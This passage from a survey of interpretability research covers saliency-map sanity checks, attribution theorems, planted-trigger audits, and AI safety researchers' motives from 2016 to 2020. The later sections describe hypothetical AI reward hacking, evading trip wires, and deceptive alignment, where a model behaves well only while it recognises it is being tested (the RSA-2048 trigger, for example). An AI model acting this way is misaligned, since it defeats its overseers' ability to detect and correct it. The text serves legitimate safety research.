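Some of the most detailed criticism came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), a group that included several developers of LRP. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. In an occlusion test, the group replaced the 30 regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell. Across 1,000 photographs and three networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation had done worse than those three methods in the randomization test.

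They traced part of the contradiction to the measure of similarity. The structural similarity index compares two maps, A and B, patch by patch, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in each patch, σ_AB is their covariance (how far the two maps rise and fall together), and c is a small constant. If the patches are identical, the factor is 1. If they are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0, and with variances of 1 and c = 0.01 the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Low similarity counts as a good result, so a method that displayed random numbers would get nearly the best possible mark. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

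Randomizing from the output downwards also changes less than it seems to. If the first layer of a scan reader gives a pixel a weight of zero, randomizing later layers cannot make the output depend on that pixel, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomization. Weakly activated regions are a less extreme case. Binder and colleagues proved that large activations will probably still contribute more than small ones to a neuron with random weights.

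Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output. If the input is 10 and the layer multiplies it by a weight of 0.1, the result is 10 + 1 = 11. If randomization changes the weight to −0.1, the result is 9. Both results consist mostly of the copied input, so a faithful explanation should not change much. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, a network with skip connections, its scores for the 1,000 labels remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

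These arguments succeed against the practice of ranking methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether randomization affects a map at all. Their arguments defend guided backpropagation less well, because Adebayo and colleagues continued until every weight was random, which left no learned features in the lower layers to justify an unchanged map. Guided backpropagation may also have succeeded in the occlusion test because it redraws the edges of the main object. A method that does this will pick out regions that matter to most image classifiers, whether or not it reflects the classifier being explained.

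### Why later layers drop out

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) avoided many of the disputes about pictures and similarity measures by using mathematical analysis. They studied methods that modify the backward pass, including the version of LRP that counts only positive inputs. Such methods multiply a signal by one matrix per layer, and in this version of LRP the matrices have no negative entries. They proved that the product of many such matrices approaches rank 1 under certain conditions, so every starting signal ends up pointing in the same direction.

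Suppose, for example, that each layer turns a signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b), and that the backward pass starts with (1, 0) for one label and (0, 1) for another. After one layer the signals are (2, 1) and (1, 2). After three they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), which look nearly identical once scaled for display. Neither the label nor the network's later layers have much influence on the finished map, because the label determines only the starting signal and the later layers determine only the first few multiplications of the backward pass.

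Negative entries can prevent this. If each layer turns (a, b) into (a − b, a + b), the same two starting signals become (−2, 2) and (−2, −2) after three layers, which are still at right angles. The argument doesn't cover LRP's basic rule, because that rule keeps negative contributions. Of the modified methods the group tested, only DeepLIFT produced output that depended on the later layers.

The proof is better evidence against the methods it covers than any collection of similar-looking maps. But as *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) points out, it does not cover guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals but keeps negative weights. The paper offers a broader account in which the backward signal aligns with the input as it passes down through the layers, and a change to the weights alters the map if it breaks that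 alignment. This fits the earlier finding by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image.

### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the parameter randomization test. One, the smooth version, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, so that noise no longer raises a method's score. It also randomizes the network from the input upwards, which removes the learned features that top-down randomization leaves in place. Three of the four researchers worked at the same institutes as LRP's developers, and two had worked with Binder on his critique.

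Noise seems to account for only a modest part of the differences between methods. If it were the main reason for the gradient's good results, averaging should have removed most of the gradient's advantage. The gradient did score worse after averaging, but the largest difference in similarity between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the VGG-16 network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. However, averaging over 50 copies may leave some noise behind.

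The efficient version compares only two maps, one for the trained network and one for a fully randomized network, and does not measure their similarity. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The result is the relative increase:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A random network has nothing to explain, so a faithful method should produce a more disordered map for it. Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all ten passed when the test was treated as a yes-or-no check, but none was best on every task. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient. In some settings, a map of random numbers ranked slightly above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

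The efficient version also has a flaw, because it computes entropy from binned scores, which do not record where each score is. If a map gives the lung pixel 5 and every other pixel 0, and after randomization gives the corner pixel 5 and every other pixel 0, the entropy is the same and the test registers no change.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were, meaning whether their results stayed stable after slight disturbances to the image or network and changed after severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original and both new versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, with the new ones usually slightly ahead. A user can still randomize all the weights of her own network, keep the signs, and reject a method whose map hardly changes, but she has no good reason to choose among the remaining methods by their scores.

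### What complete and linear attributions cannot show

The randomization tests check whether a map depends on the network. A user usually wants to know something more specific, such as whether the network would give a different answer if one part of the image changed. Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that a large class of methods can fail completely at answering such questions.

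The theorem applies to methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear (the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's scores).

Two small networks with one input each show the problem:

A(x) = ReLU(x)

B(x) = 3 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 1)

Both networks output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 2 at x = 2. There is only one feature, so any complete method must give it a score of 2 in both networks. But if x rises to 2.5, A's output rises to 2.5 and B's falls to 1.5. A user cannot tell from the score whether increasing x would raise or lower the output, because the score depends only on the two endpoints and B changes direction between them.

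In a network with many inputs, completeness fixes only the total. Linearity helps to carry the problem over to individual features. If a network adds up a separate function of each pixel, Integrated Gradients and SHAP score each pixel as if it were alone. Suppose the corner of a scan, with brightness C, contributes

5 × ReLU(C) − 10 × ReLU(C − 0.3)

At C = 0.6 this is 3 − 3 = 0, the same as for a black corner. The corner's score is therefore 0, as it would be if the network ignored the corner. Yet darkening the corner to 0.3 would raise the output by 1.5. Someone checking whether the network relies on letters in the corner would wrongly conclude that it does not.

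Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a test that uses the scores to decide between two possibilities, for example that a feature raises the output nearby or that it lowers it. In the worst case, the test is no better than guessing at random: if it correctly flags 80% of the networks of one kind, it also wrongly flags at least 80% of the other kind. The proof applies to classes of models flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input, which include neural networks.

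The scores can still be used to divide up the difference between two outputs, which may be all that someone wants from an explanation of a past decision. For a simple enough model, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, they also show how the output would change if the inputs changed. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete, and for a tiny change the gradient correctly gives 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitably altered inputs. In the example, running each network once at x = 2.5 is enough to answer the question.

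This is a worst-case result, so trained networks may behave better, but a user cannot tell from the scores alone whether hers does. Running the model directly is also limited, because she has to know which change to try.

### The horse classifier

Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found a fault without knowing what to look for. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), they used LRP to examine a classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs. The classifier was an older type of model, not a deep neural network, but it recognised horses about as well as a network did. The maps for many of the horse pictures highlighted a line of text near the bottom edge, which was the source tag of a photographic archive. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag.

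The researchers then confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. It no longer recognised a horse when they removed the tag from the picture, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they added the tag. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.

The group also wrote a program that sorts similar maps into clusters, so that they did not have to study every map by hand. It found four clusters for the horse pictures. One contained maps that highlighted a horse and rider, and another contained maps that highlighted hurdles and other surroundings. The other two contained maps that highlighted the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures. These clusters are closer to what a safety researcher needs than a single map is, because they summarise the strategies a model uses across a whole collection.

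The discovery is good evidence that saliency maps can expose an unknown fault, and the follow-up experiments make it much more convincing than the maps alone. But the conditions were favourable. The tag was present in the pictures researchers examined, and it was visible, compact, and usually in the same place. Anyone could also see that it had nothing to do with horses. A single success also can't show how many faults the maps missed. To measure that, researchers need to know what faults a model has, and the simplest way to know is to plant them.

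### Suspected and unsuspected cues

Julius Adebayo, the lead author of the randomization tests, later ran such trials with different co-authors. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), they planted several kinds of fault. For one, they trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The saliency maps revealed that the network relied on the background. The maps were unreliable for identifying mislabeled training pictures, and methods that modify the backward pass were ineffective when the fault was in the network's later layers.

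The researchers also asked 54 people to judge whether various dog-breed classifiers, some of them defective, were good enough to recommend. Participants saw saliency maps along with the classifiers' answers, but relied mainly on whether the answers were right. This is a poor sign for cases where a faulty model still gives correct answers, which matter most because people can't detect the fault from the answers alone.

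In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Michael Muelly and colleagues turned to faults that users do not suspect. They planted three kinds of cue in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs: a text tag like a hospital's, a stripe, and a blurred background. After making sure that networks trained on these images relied on the cues, they tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation, one that measures the influence of concepts chosen by the user and one that lists the training examples most relevant to an answer.

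The trial separated three situations. In the first, the user suspects a particular cue and checks whether the explanations for pictures containing it point to it. In the second, the user has only ordinary pictures and must notice that the explanations differ from those of a sound network. The third checks for false alarms by giving a sound network pictures that contain the cue. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know the cue, especially when it was the blur. The saliency methods also raised false alarms, in which their maps indicated reliance on a cue that the network did not use.

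Some of these failures would occur even with a perfectly faithful method. As with the two-neuron scan reader, a correct map of a picture without the cue cannot show what the cue would do. When the cue is a blur, a highlighted background is as ambiguous as the snow behind the wolves, because the network could be using the blur or the scenery. The false alarms are harder to excuse, because methods that tend to reproduce edges would plausibly highlight a sharp-edged tag whether or not the network uses it.

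### Anomalous networks and planted triggers

In *Auditing Visualizations* (2022), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt tested visualization methods without human viewers. They trained some image classifiers normally, from different random starting weights, and others with an anomaly, such as a planted trigger or a spurious cue. For each method, they measured whether the pictures for an anomalous network differed from the normal networks' pictures more than those pictures differed from one another. This comparison is necessary because two normal networks also produce somewhat different pictures.

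The methods detected drastically abnormal networks but had difficulty detecting subtler anomalies. They also often failed to identify the images that caused the abnormal behaviour, such as those containing the spurious cue. The trial supplied sound networks for comparison, an advantage that an auditor rarely has. However, a numerical distance between pictures can miss a small detail that a person would recognise at once, as people recognised the tag on the horse photographs.

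Stephen Casper and colleagues made the search easier still in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They gave an ImageNet classifier 12 planted triggers that each caused a particular wrong answer. Four were small patches, four were changes of visual style, and four were natural features such as everyday objects. They tested 16 attribution and saliency methods on images that already contained a patch, and measured how closely each map matched the patch's position.

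Most of the methods did no better than a blank map, which gives every pixel the same score. Occlusion, the sliding-square technique of Zeiler and Fergus, was one of the few that stood out. This is unsurprising, because covering the patch removes the trigger and restores the right answer, and occlusion measures that change directly. The comparison depends on how one scores a map. A noisy map whose brightest point lies on the patch might still help a person, even if its average distance from the patch is large. But finding an image that contains the trigger and sets off the wrong answer is already most of the search.

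Casper and colleagues argue that tools which analyse a network on a given set of images can only reveal how it responds to features in those images. They therefore also tested seven methods that generate images the network responds to strongly, which require no example of the trigger. Participants looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Some methods helped, but participants still missed many triggers, and an auditor in a real search would have no list of options. Researchers later used the same basic design, in which one party plants a flaw and another searches for it, to audit language models given hidden aims.

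In these trials, the people who planted the faults did not tamper with the explanations. Whoever controls a model can also manipulate its explanations, so a saliency map from an untrusted developer that shows no fault is even weaker evidence than these results suggest.

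## What AI safety researchers wanted from interpretability, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, some AI safety researchers came to suspect that a sufficiently capable model might one day know that people would inspect it and have a reason to mislead them, as a developer who manipulates a saliency map does. They wanted inspection methods that would work even on such a model, although most of them expected to use the methods on simpler faults first.

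### Accidents and oversight

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought much of the public discussion dwelt on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines, and proposed problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if it were rewarded for not seeing any mess.

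"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes five problems: side effects, reward hacking (such as a cleaning robot closing its eyes so that it sees no mess), oversight that is impractical to provide often, safe exploration, and situations unlike the training data. Interpretability is not one of the five, but some of the suggested solutions involve transparency. One is to train an agent so that an observer can work out its goal from its actions. Another is to give the agent its true reward only occasionally, after a careful evaluation, and let it learn to predict that reward from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether the user looks satisfied. Such an agent may have a reason to keep people informed, because hiding a mess under the rug would make the user's reaction useless for predicting the reward.

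These proposals, like the paper's idea of a trip wire, rely on what people can learn from an agent's behaviour. A trip wire is a weakness that developers deliberately leave in the system and monitor to see whether the agent exploits it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while continuing to do less obvious harm. Developers who monitored only the trip wire could not distinguish that agent from a safe one.

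Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors, also worked on a problem he called informed oversight, which is how to judge an action when the system that chose it knows something the judge does not. If the robot pushes rubbish behind a cabinet, a supervisor who sees a clean floor will reward it. Even if she is cleverer than the robot, she may not know where the rubbish went, but she could find out if she could read the robot's internal record of where it put things. Interpretability could therefore help people give the right rewards during training, as well as inspect the finished system.

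### The worst case

In February 2018, Christiano published a post on how to guarantee that a model never fails catastrophically, even on rare inputs. He was mainly interested in malign failures, in which a model applies its intelligence to doing something actively bad, rather than in damage caused by incompetence. He described three approaches. They all seemed very difficult to him, but he thought they could complement one another.

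One approach is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause a catastrophe and train the model not to fail on them. Christiano worried that the search would always miss some failures. He supposed, for example, that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so that the tenth takes 17 minutes and the thirtieth takes 34 years. The world is far more complex than any test, so it could still produce the thirtieth. Another approach is verification, which means proving mathematically that no input makes the system misbehave. Such proofs are difficult for large networks, and they require a precise definition of misbehaviour, which nobody knows how to write for a system that acts in the world.

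The remaining approach is transparency, which for Christiano meant looking inside a model to see what it is thinking. One of the two papers he cited as examples was the one in which Simonyan and colleagues had introduced gradient saliency maps, so at this point a safety researcher could still see that work as part of his own programme. (The same paper also generated images that a network responds to strongly, which may be what he had in mind.)

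He illustrated what transparency could add with a thought experiment in which aliens breed humans to solve mathematical problems, selecting them for generations until every human reliably does so. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that humans will always solve the problems they are given. If they could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would escape at the first opportunity.

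Christiano also argued that an inspector might not need to find the input that triggers the failure. He reasoned that a malign failure requires intelligence, and that training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. The part that would cause the failure must therefore already run during training, including some kind of check for whether the right conditions have arrived. An inspector could look for that check while the model processes ordinary inputs.

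The two-neuron scan reader is far too simple to be malign, but it illustrates his point. When the corner of the scan is dark, the corner neuron is inactive and a gradient map shows nothing there. The network has still computed whether the corner is bright, and someone could have noticed this by reading the neuron's sum instead of its effect on the score.

Christiano warned that the argument was extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. He also assumed an inspector much smarter than the model, and hoped that people working with AI systems could fill that role. He cautioned against repeatedly finding failures with transparency tools and training them away, since this could leave only the failures that people don't understand. He said that someone who discovered a potential catastrophe should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project. One reader objected that transparency could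 make systems safer but couldn't guarantee safety, because the tools might not reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. This objection seems right, and Christiano's caution about repeated use supports it.

### A network rewritten as a program

Daniel Filan, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, described a more exact goal in a post that CHAI announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (June 2018). He wanted tools that take a trained network and output something like pseudocode, an informal program that developers could read without running the system. This is what he meant by "mechanistic". The program could use large steps such as "sort" or "detect cats", but each would have to break down into smaller steps until someone could understand every piece with pen and paper within an hour.

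For the scan reader, the program might be:

- lung evidence = the amount by which the lung pixel's brightness exceeds 0.2, if it does
- corner evidence = the amount by which the corner pixel's brightness exceeds 0.5, if it does
- answer "diseased" if 2 × lung evidence + 3 × corner evidence is more than 0.5

Filan required that replacing every large step in such a program with the smaller steps it stands for should produce the original network, or one so close to it that the differences don't matter. In case they do matter, he added, developers should presumably deploy the reconstructed network instead of the original. He also required the steps to mean something to a person. Describing a 256-layer network as "apply the first 128 layers, then the last 128" is accurate but explains nothing. A useful description might say that the network combines edges into floppy ears and the ears into a dog.

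This is a much stricter standard than an attribution method has to meet. LIME's weighted sum, for example, came to 5.8 when the network's output was 6, even at the input it was explaining, and nobody would run it in place of the network. In 2023, Filan added a note to his post saying that conversations with Chris Olah had probably influenced it, including its use of "mechanistic" for a kind of interpretability distinct from the standard one.

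Wei Dai, a programmer who took part in many of these discussions, doubted that the program would be readable. He had once rewritten part of a software library from scratch because he couldn't find a bug in someone else's highly optimized code, and his clearer version ran significantly slower. He expected a network as capable as a human to turn into a mass of interacting modules that no team could follow, which he called "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". He thought that training a network to be understandable as well as capable would be much harder, and perhaps impossible. Filan replied that developers might be able to make networks easier to understand by optimizing some fairly simple quantity during training, though he didn't yet know what it was.

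### Why a deceptive model would pass its tests

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gave researchers terms for describing hidden aims in models. It describes a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that is itself an optimizer, meaning roughly that it searches for actions that score well on some objective. The base objective is the one the training procedure rewards, and the mesa-objective is the one the model has acquired. The two can differ and still lead to the same behaviour on the training data. In deceptive alignment, the model understands the base objective and pursues it, but only as a means to its own objective.

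Suppose training rewards a cleaning robot for a clean office, but the robot somehow acquires the aim of hoarding bottles of bleach. Training lasts 100 days, after which the robot works unsupervised for 1,000 days. It can hoard 10 bottles a day. If it starts on the first day, its trainers notice that evening and train the aim away, so it gets only 10 bottles. If it cleans faithfully until training ends and then starts hoarding, it gets 10,000. A robot that can work this out will clean faithfully during training so that it can hoard more bleach afterwards.

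To do this, the robot must have an aim that extends beyond the current day, know that it is in training and what its trainers reward, and expect their corrections to stop at some point. A scan reader has none of these abilities, but a more capable system might have them, and developers want some of them, such as planning ahead.

Now suppose that one model in ten has a serious fault, and a developer runs 100 tests on a model. If the fault is an ordinary one that makes a model fail 5% of tests, a faulty model has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of passing all 100. A clean record therefore reduces the chance that the model is faulty from 10% to less than 0.1%. But if the faulty models are deceptive and always recognise a test, they pass every test just as sound models do, so the chance stays at 10% however many tests the developer runs.

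A developer could try to make the tests indistinguishable from real use. This would work against an easily fooled model, but the developer would have to anticipate every clue the model might use, and some clues are impossible to fake. In a 2020 post, Filan gave the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A model could behave well until it sees the factors, which it could check by multiplying them. Testers can't show it the factors, but it may well encounter them one day in real use.

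Retraining the model whenever a test catches it misbehaving doesn't necessarily help either. Retraining may give the model a better aim or only make it better at recognising tests, and the developer would see the same improvement in both cases. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also addressed models that do well in training but still behave unacceptably on some input.

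The deceptive robot differs from a sound one in its reason for cleaning. That reason is part of the computation that produces its behaviour, but during training the difference does not change the behaviour. Researchers who took the argument seriously therefore wanted to examine the computation directly, for example to find out whether the model represents that it is being observed and how it uses this information. They were looking for misaligned cognition, which is internal computation that serves aims other than those the designers intended, whether or not it has yet shown in behaviour.

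In 2019 the argument was theoretical. Nobody had found a deceptively aligned model, and the networks that interpretability researchers could study in any detail were mostly image classifiers, which had no goals to conceal. The argument shows that behavioural tests could not rule out a deceptively aligned model if training produced one. How likely training is to produce one, and whether people could recognise deceptive reasoning if they looked for it, are separate questions.

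### Olah's four uses

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was leading an interpretability team called Clarity at OpenAI. His reasons for the work went beyond deception. Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the paper on learned optimization, summarized them after long conversations with him. Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) listed four uses of interpretability in Olah's order of importance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Olah commented that this was "a pretty accurate description" of his views, but that much of the thinking came from his colleagues and others around *Distill*, an online journal he had helped found.

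The first goal was to audit systems before deploying them. Developers would use every interpretability tool they had to check what a system had learned, and if they found something dangerous they could discard the system and try again. Olah didn't want this to depend on luck, so his team measured its progress with an exercise called the auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out what changed, using interpretability tools but without looking at the images the network gets wrong.

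That restriction makes the game a better model of a safety audit than most trials of saliency maps. A saliency map for a picture of a dog and a cat could be informative, but the auditor would first have to think of combining the two, and a network with 1,000 labels has 499,500 possible pairs. The game also has a known answer, so nobody can pass with an explanation that is merely convincing.

According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, auditing could help a lot as long as the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. Hubinger gives deceptive alignment as a possible reason an AI might try to deceive them. In the auditing game, a person hides the flaw, but the altered network does nothing to keep it hidden. Success would therefore be good evidence that auditors can find an unintended rule, such as a reliance on letters in the corner of a scan, but weaker evidence that they could find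 an aim the model is concealing.

Olah also proposed using interpretability to design models deliberately. Machine learning researchers mostly tried out techniques and kept those that improved a benchmark score. If they understood why their models worked, they could design them with that knowledge and would know more about how the models might fail. He compared this to building bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure, they will notice when nobody has analysed a bridge.

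Interpretability could also let people give feedback on a model's process and not just its answers, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. This would address the problem of informed oversight, since the supervisor could reward the robot for putting the rubbish in the bin instead of for a floor that looks clean. Olah and his co-authors had warned in an earlier article that a model rewarded for looking right in the interface may learn to fool the people who use it. Training on an inspection tool's output may also ruin the tool as an independent check, much as Christiano had feared.

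In the last use, "microscope AI", developers would avoid building systems that act in the world. They would train a model only to make predictions, then examine its internals to learn what it had discovered. Olah's example was Google Translate, which people normally use for its translations but could instead study for the knowledge of languages it must contain. Olah thought microscopes probably couldn't compete with systems that act on their own, and he placed most of his hope in the other uses. Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, suggested the game of go as a natural test. Players had learned a lot from watching strong go programs play, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about go by looking inside one.

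All four uses assume that people can understand large networks. Olah believed they could with enough work, even if that meant inspecting every neuron. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel's source code, but it would be readable and faithful to the network. In his theory, very simple models are easy to interpret, while somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts. Stronger models have clearer concepts, until they surpass people and start using concepts that are just as clear but alien. His evidence was that Inception v1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Filan found this evidence unconvincing because nobody yet understood how those networks build their apparent concepts. Researchers have since tested Olah's prediction on other models.

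### What an inspection method would have to do

The table sets out four requirements that follow from these arguments and compares them with what attribution methods offered by 2020.

| Requirement | Why safety researchers needed it | What attribution methods offered |
|---|---|---|
| Covers untested inputs | A dangerous rule may take effect only on rare inputs | Scores for one input at a time |
| Shows content as well as location | An inspector has to know what a network detects and what it does with the result | A marked region or word, which might matter for many reasons |
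| Depends on the weights | The weights contain everything the network has learned | Gradient and Grad-CAM: yes. Guided backpropagation: hardly, on ordinary photographs |
| Resists a model that games the inspection | A deceptive model has a reason to hide its aims | No protection; people could already make some maps show whatever they liked |

Attribution methods do badly on these requirements mainly because their developers were trying to answer questions like the patient's about a single scan. Only one requirement, that the explanation depend on the model's weights, matters equally to the patient and the safety researcher. The randomization tests examined that requirement.

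If anyone could produce Filan's pseudocode, it would meet the first three requirements by definition, and it might partly meet the fourth. A complete and exact reconstruction would include every computation in the model, so a computation could stay hidden only if people read that part and misunderstood it. An approximate reconstruction could also leave the computation out.

How much a reconstruction reveals depends on how closely it must match the original network. When Wei Dai asked what Olah meant by a "faithful" reconstruction, Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team answered that it should be able to replace the original without affecting its final accuracy, so weights that make no difference to accuracy could be removed. This test would be demanding for most purposes, but it measures behaviour, so it has the weakness that inspection was supposed to overcome. Suppose a hospital's network has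 a neuron that responds to a bright corner in a scan, but none of the test scans has one. Deleting that neuron leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the reconstruction counts as faithful even though it lacks the one part a safety researcher needs to see. Filan's suggestion to deploy the reconstruction solves this problem, because the hospital would then be using a network without the corner neuron.

### Gradual and sudden progress

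Not everyone in AI safety was optimistic about interpretability. In an October 2019 forum thread, one participant complained that the wave of optimism reminded him of people who first hear about advanced AI and assume it will be beneficial. He had asked several of the optimists sceptical questions and hadn't got good answers. He thought that having people read reverse-engineered networks and give feedback on them during training would be far too expensive, and that competition would lead companies to deploy systems they hadn't checked.

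Rohin Shah, another researcher at CHAI, replied that it depends on how AI develops. If progress is sudden, or if people want a proof that a system is safe, interpretability is unlikely to give them what they need. If progress is gradual, ordinary engineering practice should work reasonably well, and that obviously includes looking inside a system to see what is wrong with it. He added that this assumes the first failure won't be fatal, since ordinary engineering achieves high but not perfect reliability. Shah expected gradual progress. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, reports that he put the chance of AI being safe without additional intervention at 90% and expected systems to become more interpretable as they grew more powerful.

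The sceptic agreed that interpretability might help people notice that a system was misaligned, but said he had been objecting to the idea that it would solve the problem. Auditing only requires people to notice misalignment, while feedback on process is meant to correct the model, takes more resources and is more easily corrupted. But noticing misalignment helps only if someone then decides not to deploy the system, which Shah described as a problem of social coordination.

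Another participant argued that an incomplete understanding might be good enough. Engineers design bridges without using quantum mechanics, and their simpler theories are slightly wrong, but a bridge doesn't seek out the cases where the theory fails. When someone pointed out that one of his own posts seemed to argue the opposite, he agreed on reflection that some models might exploit the gaps, and that a naive use of interpretability tools could then fail. The disagreement about errors therefore depended on whether the network was deceptive. An explanation that is right 95% of the time is valuable if the network is like a bridge, but a deceptive network will cause trouble in the other 5% of cases.

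### The price of understanding

Filan restated his case in 2020. He wanted developers to be able to determine, before deployment, whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He thought simulations wouldn't be enough, because some situations, such as those the head of Amazon might face, are too complicated to simulate, and a system changes the world it acts in. Shah agreed that analysing networks was useful and that more people should do it, but he didn't believe it would prevent a catastrophe in the way Filan described.

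His main reason was cost. He estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50, while Olah and his colleagues had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 a year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. Shah acknowledged that some corrections would lower the ratio, such as counting the cost of collecting the training data, which might cut it by a factor of ten. Later efforts could also build on lessons from the first. But he thought developers would be unwilling to pay for the work even if it cost only 100 times as much as training, and Filan agreed that 100 times was probably too much.

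They differed on how the cost would grow. Shah expected that understanding a network would at best take effort in proportion to its size, and probably more. Filan replied that training costs rise faster than size too. He used a recent paper on language models, in which the error falls as C^−0.05 when computing cost C is the only limit, and as N^−0.08 when the number of parameters N (the weights and biases) is. If the two limits bind together, then

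C^−0.05 = N^−0.08, so C = N^1.6

Doubling the number of parameters would then triple the cost of training, and the effort spent on understanding could also triple without taking up a larger share of the budget. Shah found the estimate reasonable but doubted that understanding would scale so well, because he expected superhuman systems to use unfamiliar concepts and expected people to find inputs such as DNA sequences harder to work with than photographs. The calculation also leaves out the starting ratio, which was the more serious problem because keeping it constant would still leave a factor of 50,000.

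Shah also objected that Filan had chosen an unnecessarily hard problem. He quoted Hubinger, who had written that if someone can hand you any model and you have to determine whether it is deceptive, "you've already lost". By that stage the model may be capable enough to mislead its inspectors, and its developers have little control over how its reasoning is organised. Hubinger thought it better to design the training process so that a deceptive model never arises. Shah listed several other ways to prevent a catastrophe, including laws against building powerful AI, more caution among researchers, and safety benchmarks that grow as new problems appear. He considered all of them more plausible than developers detecting the danger by fully understanding a finished system.

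Filan imagined that someone would first develop a theory of how to build a safe system, then build it, and then use transparency to check whether it had worked. He said this plan didn't depend on judging an arbitrary network. He was also looking for ways to train networks that divide into separate, readable modules. Shah thought partial success could support the measures on his list. For example, researchers might train a small deceptive model and show how its deception works, which would convince people more than strange behaviour that could be a bug.

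Hubinger's objection applies when a model is first inspected after training. It doesn't rule out inspection during training, which he had suggested in his post on Olah. The Clarity team was working on what it called model diffing, a way to compare two networks and describe how their concepts differ. An overseer could use it to track how a model changes between stages of training, starting when the model is still too simple to deceive anyone.

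## From feature visualization to circuits, and how the field split, 2015 to 2021

The Clarity team's methods grew out of a 2015 attempt by Google researchers to visualize how networks process images. The psychedelic results became popular as art under the name DeepDream. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post on Google's research blog, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) describe how this work continued in *Distill*, with articles on what individual neurons do. By 2020 it had led to circuit analysis, a method of working out part of a network's computation from its weights.

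### Making an image that activates a neuron

Whereas a saliency map starts from an image, feature visualization starts from a neuron and produces an image that activates it strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, called this and attribution the two major threads of interpretability research. In its simplest form, the task is to find

x* = the image x that maximises a(x)

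where a(x) is the neuron's activation. A program starts with random noise, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats. Most pictures in the article took 2,560 steps. A gradient saliency map displays such a gradient, whereas feature visualization uses it to alter the image.

The target can also be a whole channel or the score for a label. The researchers got better pictures by maximising a label's score than its probability, perhaps because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other labels unlikely.

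In the two-neuron scan reader, the corner neuron's activation is ReLU(C − 0.5). Suppose the program starts with a lung brightness of 0.7 and a corner brightness of 0.2. The neuron is inactive and its gradient is zero, so the program has to maximise the sum inside the ReLU, C − 0.5, instead. The gradient of that sum is 1 for the corner pixel and 0 for the lung pixel, so in steps of 0.1 the corner reaches its maximum of 1 after eight steps and the lung stays at 0.7. The finished picture has a bright corner, so an inspector could discover what the neuron detects without any scans that have a letter in the corner.

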